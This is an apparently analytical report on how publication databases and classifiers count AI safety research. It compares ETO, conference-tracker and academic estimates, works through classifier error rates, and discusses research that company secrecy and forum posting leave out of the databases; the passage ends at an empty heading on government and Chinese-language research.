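# Publication Data as Evidence for AI Governance and Research Funding

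## Publication data and the decisions they are meant to inform

Bibliometrics is the measurement of research using records of publications and their authors, keywords and citations. In the debate over artificial intelligence, it supplies the numbers behind claims about how much AI safety research exists, which countries lead in AI and which problems researchers neglect. It is appealing because papers are public and anyone with a good database can count them, while companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety research and no register lists the people who do it.

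Counting AI safety papers requires a definition of AI safety. A broad definition includes robustness (whether a system keeps working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, bias and the testing of any AI system. A narrow definition includes only the alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. A study of bias in a bank's loan software would count under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

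The figures come mainly from two American universities. At Georgetown, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre that opened in 2019, builds the data, and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has offered them through free online tools since 2022. At Stanford, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on all of AI. ETO found no authoritative journal of AI safety, no single category for it in the leading repositories and no accepted standard for what counts, so its staff wrote their own broad definition.

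### What a publication record contains

A publication record is a database entry that describes one paper. A full record lists the paper's title, abstract, year, journal or conference, authors, their affiliations, references and sometimes its acknowledged funders. Analysts use the title and abstract to decide what a paper is about, and the affiliations to assign it to a country or company. They count its citations by searching the reference lists of later papers, and use funding acknowledgements to link it to its funders.

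Many publication records are incomplete. ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus*, the database behind the Georgetown tools, has records for more than 280 million articles. Of these, 51% have no abstract in any language, a quarter have no journal or conference, and 21% have no author. The database also lists no country for 28% of its distinct organisations. A paper without affiliations still counts towards its field's total but can be missing from the country tables, so the total and the national breakdown cover slightly different sets of papers.

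### From records to an indicator

Turning such records into an indicator takes four steps: collecting them, removing duplicates, classifying and counting.

A study's corpus is the set of records it collects, and its coverage is the share of all relevant research that the corpus contains. No corpus has full coverage, if only because companies and armed forces keep much of their research private. ETO refreshes its corpus weekly from five sources: the Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post papers before formal publication. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier version of the corpus with six sources, including the commercial database Web of Science, which the current documentation no longer lists. Two editions of an indicator can therefore differ even when the underlying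 research has not changed.

Duplicates arise because the same work may appear as a preprint, then as a conference paper, then in a journal. ETO treats two records as the same article if they match on at least two of four things: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match, and a further rule catches near-identical texts from the same year. The merged record takes the earliest year listed. Where the sources disagree about the journal or conference, ETO keeps the name that comes last in dictionary order, a choice it describes in its documentation as semi-arbitrary. Records with few details are harder to match, and some papers stay in the corpus twice.

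Classification is the step that matters most for AI safety. The oldest method is a list of keywords, which is simple to run, but Aiken and colleagues point out that it is slow to build and can become outdated as terminology changes. Another method uses an algorithm to group papers that cite one another or share references into research clusters. Clusters can include relevant papers that don't use the expected words, but they seldom match a topic exactly. Most current figures rely on a classifier, a program that uses a paper's title and abstract to decide whether it belongs to a topic.

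To build the one for AI safety, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same papers, and the two sets agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough sorting rules, most of them matches on words, venues or dates, and trained a statistical model on the labels those rules produced.

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of the papers it selects that belong to the topic, and recall is the share of all papers on the topic that it selects. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 AI papers in a corpus concern safety. If the classifier selects 110 papers and 80 of them concern safety, its precision is 80 out of 110, or 73%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. ETO's AI safety classifier scored nearly the same in its own test, with a precision of 73.1% and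 a recall of 79.8%. For comparison, Aiken and colleagues reported a precision of 80% for cybersecurity, 86% for chip design and fabrication, and 88% for the development of large language models.

In the example, the classifier counts 110 safety papers when the true number is 100. The error looks tolerable because the 30 papers wrongly selected and the 20 missed nearly cancel, and anyone who knows both rates can correct the total by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. But precision depends on how common the topic is. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on another 1,000 AI papers, of which only 20 concern safety, it finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly selects about 33 of the other 980. Precision falls to one third, and the count of 49 is about two and a half times too high. ETO drew some of its test papers from conferences and workshops with a safety theme, so safety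 papers were probably more common in the test than in AI research at large, where ETO has put their share at about 2%. The published precision may therefore overstate the classifier's precision on the whole corpus. Another error lowers the count, because a paper is included only if a separate classifier has already recognised it as AI research, and any safety papers that classifier misses are left out. Nobody can tell from the published scores which error is larger.

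Papers with authors in more than one place can be counted in different ways. Whole counting gives each contributing country or organisation a full paper, while fractional counting divides one paper among them. ETO's *Research Almanac*, the online dashboard that displays the results, uses whole counting, so a paper by two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to the American total and one to the Japanese total. As a result, the national totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world, and countries whose researchers often collaborate abroad look bigger. The Almanac can also restrict some charts to the most-cited 10% of each year's papers.

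Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the same approach with different components. It takes English-language records from OpenAlex and sorts them with a program that matches titles and abstracts against a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics. The number of AI publications identified this way rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in the database. Stanford HAI adds that the number of publications does not measure their quality.

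### Four decisions and the indicator for each

The largest question people use these data to answer is how much to spend on AI safety. The usual indicator is the number of AI safety papers, or their share of all AI papers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* called the field fast-growing but still "a drop in the bucket" of AI research. A small share supports the argument that AI safety is neglected, meaning that it receives few resources relative to its importance. It is also consistent with demands such as the call by a group of leading AI researchers for one-third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethics. However, the share of papers does not measure the share of money, and deciding whether a problem is neglected also requires a judgement of its importance, which no database contains.

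A funder that has already set its budget must still decide which topics to fund. To inform that choice, analysts offer research clusters, keyword maps and breakdowns of the literature by subtopic. A keyword map places terms close together when they often appear in the same papers, and a sparse region may look like a gap worth filling. ETO's Map of Science shows clusters and lets users filter them by topic, including AI safety.

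Ministries and security agencies want to know which countries or institutions to watch or to work with. They can choose whom to watch from a ranking by papers or highly cited papers, and whom to work with from a co-authorship network. Rankings lend themselves most often to judging which countries or organisations are "ahead" or "behind", but ETO warns against using its Almanac alone for this, because published research is one activity among several and the tool omits work with neither an English title nor an English abstract.

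The last decision is when to fund or regulate an emerging topic. The available indicators are growth rates and growth forecasts. These depend most heavily on the newest records, and ETO's rule of thumb is that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. A surge can therefore look smaller than it is just when an early warning would be useful.

### What governments have done with the figures

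Government documents that cite a publication figure are much easier to find than documents that show the figure changed a budget. Showing this would require something like a formula that calculates funding from publications, or a record of what officials planned before they saw the figure and what they did afterward.

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) states that Europe's researchers led the world until 2017 in the number of scientific publications using AI, and that China and the United States have since overtaken them. It also reports that Europe has under 5% of global AI computing capacity and 3% of AI patents. The Commission then announces €108 million for a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that will pool computing power, data, talent and funding. The announcement includes no calculation linking the publication ranking to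 that sum. The same ranking could equally have supported an argument for twice the money, or for spending all of it on computers. The ranking also covers scientists who use AI in their work, so it does not measure how much safety research Europe does.

In Japan, the analysis of papers is a formal stage in choosing what to fund. The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) sets strategic objectives each year, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) then invites proposals under them. MEXT's *安全かつ快適な”人とAIの共生・協働社会”の実現* (2025) (roughly, "achieving a safe and comfortable society in which humans and AI coexist and collaborate") promises in its subtitle to take alignment into account and lists the loss of human control over AI among its concerns. Officials began with a statistical analysis of papers, expert knowledge from JST's own think tank, surveys by a national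 policy institute and evaluations of earlier programmes. They then used an expert panel's report and a think-tank workshop to identify the subject as a notable research trend. In December 2024 they discussed it with academic and industrial experts, and then wrote the objective.

JST then funded research under the objective. Its *FY2026 Strategic Basic Research Programs (CREST/PRESTO/ACT-X) Call for Research Proposals* (2026) lists two research areas under it, one in the CREST programme and one in PRESTO. An early CREST grant went to Tetsunari Inamura of Tamagawa University for *Creating a Proactive Society through Behavior Transformation in Co-living with Self-Mirroring Twins*, which suggests that an objective that mentions alignment can cover work far outside the narrow definition of AI safety.

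It is unclear how much the analysis of papers contributed, because MEXT prints none of the results. The only series in the document that resembles a publication count is submissions to AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, which rose from 615 in 2022 to 1,015 in 2023 and 1,113 in 2024. MEXT correctly describes this as an upward trend, but growth fell from 65% in 2023 to less than 10% in 2024, so a sceptical official could have concluded that the field was levelling off.

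Older Japanese objectives show the division of labour between publication data and experts more clearly. For JST's *Advanced interaction technologies within networked intelligent information environment*, analysts traced which papers cite one another and which pairs of papers later authors cite together. Officials sent the resulting material to specialists with a questionnaire, and the specialists' answers determined the notable trend. JST's *Construction of revolutional material development methods* does report a figure from a keyword search of Web of Science, which found that papers combining materials science and informatics grew by 9.8% a year from 2006 to 2015. At that rate, a literature more than doubles in nine years. The text treats this growth as a sign of importance but gives no growth rate for science as a whole for comparison.

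More recently, the ministry has used a publication figure as a target. JST's *Building an AI research pipeline* (2026) reports that MEXT wants Japan to rank third in the world for AI-related papers among the 10% most cited, and that it intends to request a substantial budget increase for AI in science. This target serves as a standard for officials to judge later whether the spending worked, rather than as a reason for the spending. Researchers who know the standard can tailor their papers to it.

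None of these Japanese and European documents cites a count of AI safety papers. The Japanese procedure shows that bibliometric analysis can be a regular step before a funding decision, but MEXT doesn't name any subject that the analysis added to its list or removed from it. No known public record shows a government or funder changing a budget because of the number of AI safety papers published.

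## Counts of AI safety papers and why they disagree

Estimates of the share of AI research that concerns safety range from about 2% to more than 8%. Most of that range comes from three counts, each defensible on its own terms. They cover different papers and years and use different definitions of safety.

### Three counts

ETO counts by far the most papers. It defines AI safety research as research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions", with minimal harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. This includes the usual topics of a broad definition, such as robustness and bias, as well as alignment, monitoring and control, and research on AI systems that work alongside people. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 through 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO had earlier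 found about 30,000 for 2017 through 2022, also 2%.

ETO's definition is broad, but it leaves out some work that many people would call AI safety. It excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, and research agendas, so a research agenda on loss of control could count under a narrow definition but not under ETO's. Because the definition also excludes indirect effects, an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments does not count, and policy papers seldom do. Annotators also leave out a paper when they cannot tell what it is about.

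The other two counts use narrow definitions and cover only conferences, which in AI carry much of the prestige that journals have in other sciences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes one of these counts, an online tracker. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety in the narrow sense; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

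In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted AI safety papers as part of a study of whether safety research deals with racism against Black people. They collected 69,290 main-track papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences (four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics). They defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, because the leading AI developers use this definition in their safety frameworks. They put work on robustness and explanation for ordinary systems in a separate reliability class. They found 2,182 safety papers, and the yearly share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

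| | ETO | Conference tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | English-language AI articles of all kinds, 2018–2023 | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
| Definition | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| Method | Statistical classifier built from 83 sorting rules | One language model | Two language models in sequence, with a third as a check |
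| Safety papers | About 45,000 | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Share | About 2% over the whole period | 0.3% (2019) to 8.3% (2026) | 0.5% (2020) to 6.4% (2025) |

### Matching the years

A narrow definition should catch fewer papers than a broad one, but the table shows the reverse, mostly because its figures cover different periods. ETO's 2% is an average over six years ending in 2023, while 8.3% and 6.4% are the latest single-year figures from two fast-rising series.

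| Year | Tracker: accepted papers | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 126 in 2021–22 | 0.7% in 2021–22 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | (with 2021) | (with 2021) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
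| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

Both conference series were at 1.5% in 2023 and reached about 4% a year later, just after ETO's period ended. In total, the tracker counted 215 safety papers out of 22,661 from 2019 through 2023, or 0.9%. Silva and Oduro counted 320 out of 34,617 from 2020 through 2023, also 0.9%. Over roughly the same years, the narrow definitions produced a share less than half of ETO's.

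ETO's newer release, described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, covers 2019 through 2024, so it can be compared with the tracker over the same years. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors and gives these as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO also lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors as 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles. Safety's share is therefore about 3%, compared with 1.9% in the tracker.

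The rise from 2% to 3% between ETO's editions may not all be growth. ETO published the older share as a whole number, so it could have been anything up to 2.5%. ETO also changed its data sources in October 2025, between the two editions.

The two conference series agree closely, but they are not independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus, so most of it is also in the tracker's. Silva and Oduro use nearly the same four classes as the tracker, and both use language models from the DeepSeek family. If those models tend to mistake some kind of ordinary paper for safety research, both series will count such papers as safety research.

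### What the safety papers are divided by

Counts of papers differ far more than shares do. For 2019 through 2024, ETO finds about 96 times as many safety papers as the tracker, and its total number of papers is about 58 times as large.

ETO's total includes everything its classifier labels as AI research, published in any venue. Nearly 200,000 of the articles, roughly a tenth, apply AI to medicine. A hospital team's paper on training a program to find tumours on scans adds to the total, but such teams seldom submit to ICML or work on alignment. Removing all the medical articles, however, would raise the safety share of ETO's total only from 3.0% to 3.4%, even if none of them counted as safety research.

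Organisations also disagree about how much AI research is published. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, while ETO's latest release gives an average of more than 300,000 a year for 2019 through 2024. The same safety papers would make up a larger share of Stanford HAI's total than of ETO's.

The narrow share can exceed the broad one in the same year, without an error in either, if the two have different denominators. For example, if 3,000 of 100,000 AI papers concern safety in the broad sense, the broad share of all AI research is 3%. If 2,000 of the 100,000 appear at the top conferences, and 120 of those concern safety in the narrow sense, the narrow share of conference papers is 6%. This can happen when narrow safety papers are concentrated at those conferences. That may be true of 2025 and 2026, but nobody can check it yet because ETO's data stop at 2024.

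The choice of leading conferences makes little difference to the share of papers counted as safety research. Silva and Oduro found a share of 6.4% in 2025 with or without the three ethics conferences, which are small and publish few safety papers. The tracker's three conferences gave 6.1%. The choice of tracks within a conference could matter more. Silva and Oduro left out workshops and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well submit new safety tests. Both conference counts are best read as measures of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, which *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes as the tracker's purpose.

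### Holding the conferences fixed

Silva and Oduro's data allow a rough estimate of how much the definition alone changes the share, because it can be varied while the conferences and years stay the same. Their narrow safety class holds 3.1% of all the papers from 2020 through 2025. Their ethics class includes 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, much of which ETO would count as research on unwanted bias. Adding those papers nearly doubles the share, to 5.7%, and ETO's full definition would probably raise it further because it also includes work on robustness and explainability.

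A fourth count shows that definitions can differ in ways their short descriptions do not reveal. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each remaining paper was mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

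Roytburg and Miller count robustness and reliability as safety, so their definition is wider than Silva and Oduro's. Yet papers with only safety keywords make up 2.8% of their corpus, slightly less than Silva and Oduro's 3.1%. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller had no NeurIPS or ICML papers from 2025, the year when safety papers were most common.

Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications by matching papers on their titles. The matched papers included 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's screening model classed only 27.3% of these as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 9.6% as ethics and 32.1% as general machine learning. The reliability papers reflect a difference in scope, because Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety and Silva and Oduro do not. For the general machine learning papers, the studies disagree about whether the subject is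 safety at all. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where the caution concerns how a program learns from limited data.

The overlap is also small relative to Silva and Oduro's count. The percentages in the comparison imply that the matched papers include only about 680 of the 3,172 that their screening model classed as safety. The missing 2025 proceedings and titles that failed to match explain part of this, but they seem too few to explain all of it. The keyword filter is probably another cause. It passed 13% of NeurIPS papers but only 6% of those at ICLR and ICML, although the tracker found similar shares of safety papers at all three. Two counts can therefore both come to about 3% of the papers at overlapping conferences and still consist largely of different papers.

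### How ETO's classifier learned to recognise safety

ETO's 2% depends on the classifier described in the previous section, which had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. How the classifier was built affects how reliable those two figures are.

The team combined the 2,806 labelled papers with 15,000 unlabelled AI papers. According to ETO's *Documentation*, they used 15% of the data to develop the sorting rules, 70% to train the classifier and 15% to test it. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development papers. On average, about five rules applied to each paper, and they conflicted on roughly one paper in ten. Software merged the rules' results into provisional labels for training the classifier.

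This approach saves a great deal of reading, but the classifier mostly reproduces a set of word-matching rules, which approximate the judgement of a few people at one institution. Both the rules and the classifier are likely to miss safety papers that use unfamiliar vocabulary.

### How many errors the published scores imply

Whether the 2% is too high or too low depends on the classifier's false-positive rate, which is how often it wrongly selects a paper that has nothing to do with safety. Precision and recall do not measure this rate. ETO does not publish it, but does publish enough to calculate it for the test papers. The calculations below are based on ETO's scores but were not made by ETO.

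The F1 score for a class of papers is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. ETO reports an F1 of 76.3% for safety papers and an unweighted average of 82.5% across safety papers and all others, so the F1 for the others must be 88.7%. Only one mix of papers fits all these scores, and in a test set of 1,000 it would include about 309 safety papers. The classifier would find 247 of them and miss 62, and it would wrongly select 91 of the other 691.

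So about 31% of the test papers concerned safety, a far higher share than in AI research at large. The classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the test papers that did not concern safety.

It also helps in judging the 75% agreement between annotators. Two people who each mark 31% of papers as safety at random will agree 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the 256 papers that two people labelled had the same mix as the test set, 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, which statisticians usually call moderate. Trained colleagues with a written definition often disagreed about what AI safety research is, and a classifier that learns from their labels cannot resolve that disagreement.

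The test set was also fairly small. If the 15% split was drawn evenly from the hand-labelled papers, it contained about 420 papers, of which about 130 concerned safety. Precision and recall would then each have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points from chance alone.

### From the test set to all AI research

The classifier selects about 2% of all AI papers, so its false-positive rate across the whole corpus can be no more than about 2%. A rate of 13% is impossible because the classifier would then select at least 13% of the papers.

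The gap probably arises because much of AI research looks nothing like safety research, so a classifier can easily reject a paper on crop yields or speech recognition. The safety-themed venues in ETO's labelled set would supply many more papers that resemble safety research but aren't. Roytburg and Miller found a similar gap. In their test, the safety keywords matched 41% of papers that did not belong, but only 12% of the full corpus matched any keyword, including the ethics ones.

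A false-positive rate that is low but unknown still leaves a wide range of possible answers. The papers that a classifier selects are of two kinds, correct finds and false alarms. The observed share is therefore the recall times the true share, plus the false-positive rate times everything else. Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

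Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way to correct the verdicts of AI systems that grade other AI systems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that recall must exceed the false-positive rate, which means the classifier must do better than guessing.

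The table shows the formula's results at 80% recall, both for the 2% that ETO published and for the 3% that its latest release implies. For the 2% case, it also shows what precision would be across all AI research.

| False-positive rate in the corpus | True share if 2% observed | Precision if 2% observed | True share if 3% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% | 3.1% |
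| 1% | 1.3% | 51% | 2.5% |

Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point halves the true share. The published precision of 73.1% would hold across the corpus if the false-positive rate were about 0.55%, a twenty-fourth of the rate in the test. The rate could be that low, but the published scores don't show that it is, so the precision of ETO's classifier on AI research as a whole is unknown.

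The formula gives no usable estimate when the observed share is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a language model that judges whether two comments on a paper make similar points. The model wrongly accepted only 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), but the study still has to set its estimate to zero whenever the observed share is below that rate. A safety classifier with the same false-positive rate would have the same problem if it labelled 2% of papers as safety papers.

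The formula also assumes that error rates stay constant across everything the classifier is applied to, a weakness the same study acknowledges. This may not hold for AI safety, because the field's vocabulary changed so much during these years. A set of word-based rules may find most robustness papers from 2019 but a smaller share of the 2024 papers on language models that deceive their users. The 80% recall also comes from the test set, so it may not hold elsewhere either. With a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an observed 2% would mean a true share of 2.5%.

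ETO's staff could estimate the classifier's precision in the corpus to within about five percentage points by labelling a random 300 of the papers it selected. Measuring the false-positive rate directly would take more work because false positives are so rare among ordinary papers. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.25 percentage points would require labelling about 3,000 random papers, more than ETO labelled to build the classifier.

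### Checking one language model against another

In the two conference counts, a language model classifies every paper using the definitions it is given, instead of hand-written rules. This handles ambiguous words better. "Alignment", for instance, can mean getting an AI system to pursue its developers' aims or lining up two medical images. The classifications still need testing. The tracker's makers publish their prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can dispute a single decision, but their account gives no precision or recall.

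Silva and Oduro did test their labels, which they assigned in two stages. First, a cheap model sorted every paper into one of four classes, with uncertain cases kept as safety or ethics. This produced 3,172 safety candidates, 4.6% of the corpus. A model with longer instructions then scored how central the concern was to each candidate: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal on a par with others, and 3 for the main goal. Dropping the papers that scored 1 removed nearly a third of the safety candidates and left 2,182.

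Silva and Oduro then repeated both stages on samples of papers with Gemma 4, an openly available model from a different family. The two models gave the same answer on whether to keep or drop a paper at the initial stage 98% of the time (kappa 0.89). Agreement was much weaker on whether safety or ethics was at least a joint aim of the paper, at 85% of papers with a kappa of only 0.46.

The two figures differ because most candidates pass. When 77% of papers get the same answer, two models can often agree by chance. A kappa of 0.46 with 85% agreement implies that chance would produce agreement on about 72% of papers. The models achieved 13 of the remaining 28 percentage points. Silva and Oduro point out that kappa is known to fall sharply when one answer is this common, and they also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to the imbalance and came out at 0.79. Both measures are legitimate,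 but even by AC1 this label is less reliable than the initial screening, and Silva and Oduro name it as their weakest.

To find out which model was right, one author read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. The author sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 disagreements about aims, but in only 12 of 30 from the initial screening. In the other 18, the study's model had kept papers it should have dropped. This is expected, because the model was instructed to keep doubtful papers, and the second stage is meant to remove them.

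These checks help, but they have two gaps. First, the reader helped to write the study and its definitions, and no second person repeated the work. Second, nobody looked at papers on which both models agreed, so an error common to both would go unnoticed. The result of 29 out of 34 covers only the hardest cases, so the precision of Silva and Oduro's count across the full corpus is unknown, as it is for ETO's. The strong agreement at the first stage does make a very large error less likely.

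### How fast the field has grown

The finding that AI safety research is growing is more reliable than the estimates of its size. ETO found that the number of safety articles published per year rose 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year. Safety's share of conference papers grew 25-fold in seven years in the tracker's data, and 13-fold in five years in Silva and Oduro's. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, also found that publications have increased since 2016.

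Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole under both the broad and narrow definitions. Nine countries appear in ETO's latest lists of leading producers of both safety research and AI research, and in all nine, the number of safety articles grew faster than the number of AI articles between 2019 and 2024.

The speed of the growth is less certain than its direction. The 25-fold increase in the tracker's share depends on a starting count of only nine papers in 2019. If the model had found twelve that year, the increase would have been 19-fold.

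Silva and Oduro's 13-fold increase depends heavily on their weakest label, whether safety is a real aim of the paper. They report that the share of papers picked as candidates in the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year, and conclude that the screening did not create the trend. Both shares do rise, but a gap of that size makes far more difference to a share of 0.5% than to one of 6.4%. The candidate share rose from around 2% to around 8%, or about fourfold. The rest of the 13-fold increase is there because a much larger proportion of candidates had safety as a real aim in 2025 than in 2020. That may be a real change in the field, but it depends on the judgement on which the two models agreed least.

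Part of the growth ETO found may come from its method, which used publication year as one of the clues for sorting papers. If some of its sorting rules made recent papers more likely to be classified as safety research, they could have inflated the growth. ETO does not report how much the year affected its results. This effect is very unlikely to explain the whole rise, because both the tracker's makers and Silva and Oduro also found steep growth when they classified papers from their titles and abstracts.

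AI safety's share of papers depends on the definition and the year. The 2% figure uses a broad definition of the field and covers papers up to 2023, before safety's share at the leading conferences more than doubled in a single year. No broad count yet covers 2025 or 2026.

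## Research that publication databases miss

The counts in the previous section include only published papers that a database or conference listed. Much AI research is never published or listed. Leaving it out always makes the number of safety papers too low, but it can make safety's share of AI research either too low or too high, depending on whether the missing work contains proportionally more or less safety research than the listed work.

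Suppose a company runs 1,000 research projects, 100 of them on safety. If it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others, outsiders see 50 safety papers and 90 other papers, so safety appears to make up 36% of the company's research instead of 10%. Now suppose the company publishes everything, but puts 80 of the safety projects on a blog that no database covers. The databases then show 20 safety papers out of 920, or about 2%.

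### Company research

Leading AI companies probably publish safety research more readily than research that makes their models more capable. A paper on how models deceive their users may improve a company's reputation, while a paper on a better training method helps its competitors.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, gives figures that fit this explanation. Safety and reliability were the subject of 255 of the 1,272 company papers (20%) and 438 of the 3,140 university papers (14%). Companies may devote a larger share of their research to safety than universities do, or they may devote a smaller share and keep most of their other research private. The papers alone can't show which is true. ETO says it can't know how much hidden research exists or how including it would change its figures.

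In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke tried to measure the share of research devoted to safety at three companies, using material on the companies' own websites.

| Company | Material | Period | Items | Trend in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blog posts | 2016–2025 | 59 | Rising |
| Anthropic | Blog posts | 2021–2025 | 86 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | Papers in its publications index | From 2023 | 233 | Rising slightly |

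A version of Google's Gemini model estimated from its title alone how likely each item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety estimate to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company. The fall in Anthropic's curve was the biggest surprise, because the company has a reputation for putting safety first. Finke concluded that people judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

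Finke was confident in the measurement but doubted that it had much to do with the effort each company puts into safety. The analysis gives every item the same weight, although a post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers can take very different amounts of work. Anthropic's safety research may also have held steady while its product teams began to post more. Its 86 posts average only about 17 a year, so that could easily produce a downward trend. If 10 of 17 posts concern safety one year, and the company adds 10 product posts the next, safety's share falls from 59% to 37% with no change in safety research.

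Readers of Finke's post raised two further problems. Finke's program did not search Anthropic's separate alignment blog, so the analysis missed some of the company's safety posts. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. A reader also objected that public data cannot answer the question at all, because companies rarely share research that improves their most advanced models. Finke had expected the successful results to become public after about six months, but the reader thought most never would. DeepMind's safety share also looks smaller because it publishes a lot of work in other sciences.

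Companies may hold back safety research too. Finke knows safety researchers at DeepMind who say they have more trouble than researchers elsewhere getting resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand and concerns one company, but it is a reason not to assume that safety teams publish everything they find.

Finke recommends a different measure, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which experts grade companies on their safety practices. Its December 2025 edition found that more companies were evaluating the risks of their most advanced models. However, the reviewers thought that the evaluations covered a narrow range of risks, that the tests had weak validity, and that the outside evaluators weren't independent enough. A count of papers can't show any of this, because a poor evaluation adds as much to the total as a good one. The grades still depend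 heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that does careful work in private may score badly.

### Blog and forum posts

Databases of papers mostly leave out blog and forum posts, which alignment researchers have used heavily. This omission makes alignment research look smaller than it is, a bias in the opposite direction from the one company secrecy causes.

For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website for alignment research, though many of the posts are much shorter than a paper. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Looking only at arXiv would therefore have made the field seem smaller and more applied than it was.

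Other evidence from that period supports the same conclusion. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents named the Alignment Forum as their main platform for sharing research. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, a post encouraging researchers to write for academic audiences, reported working on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it.

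The forum has probably become less important relative to papers since then, because safety papers at the leading conferences have multiplied, but there appears to be no newer comparison like Kirchner and colleagues'. If people who used to write forum posts now write conference papers, the number of papers rises even when the amount of research does not. Some of the steep growth in the conference counts may come from researchers changing where they publish, and nobody has measured how much.

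AI safety researchers still publish forum posts and other informal work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts as a large part of safety work. Literature reviews can be narrower than databases. *AI Safety for Everyone* covered peer-reviewed research and some influential preprints found by following references, but left out the forums.

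Gaps in data collection can mislead anyone who repeats Kirchner and colleagues' exercise. Their data showed a drop after 2019 because of such a gap, and a reader who took the chart at face value would have concluded that the field was in decline.

### Government and Chinese-language research

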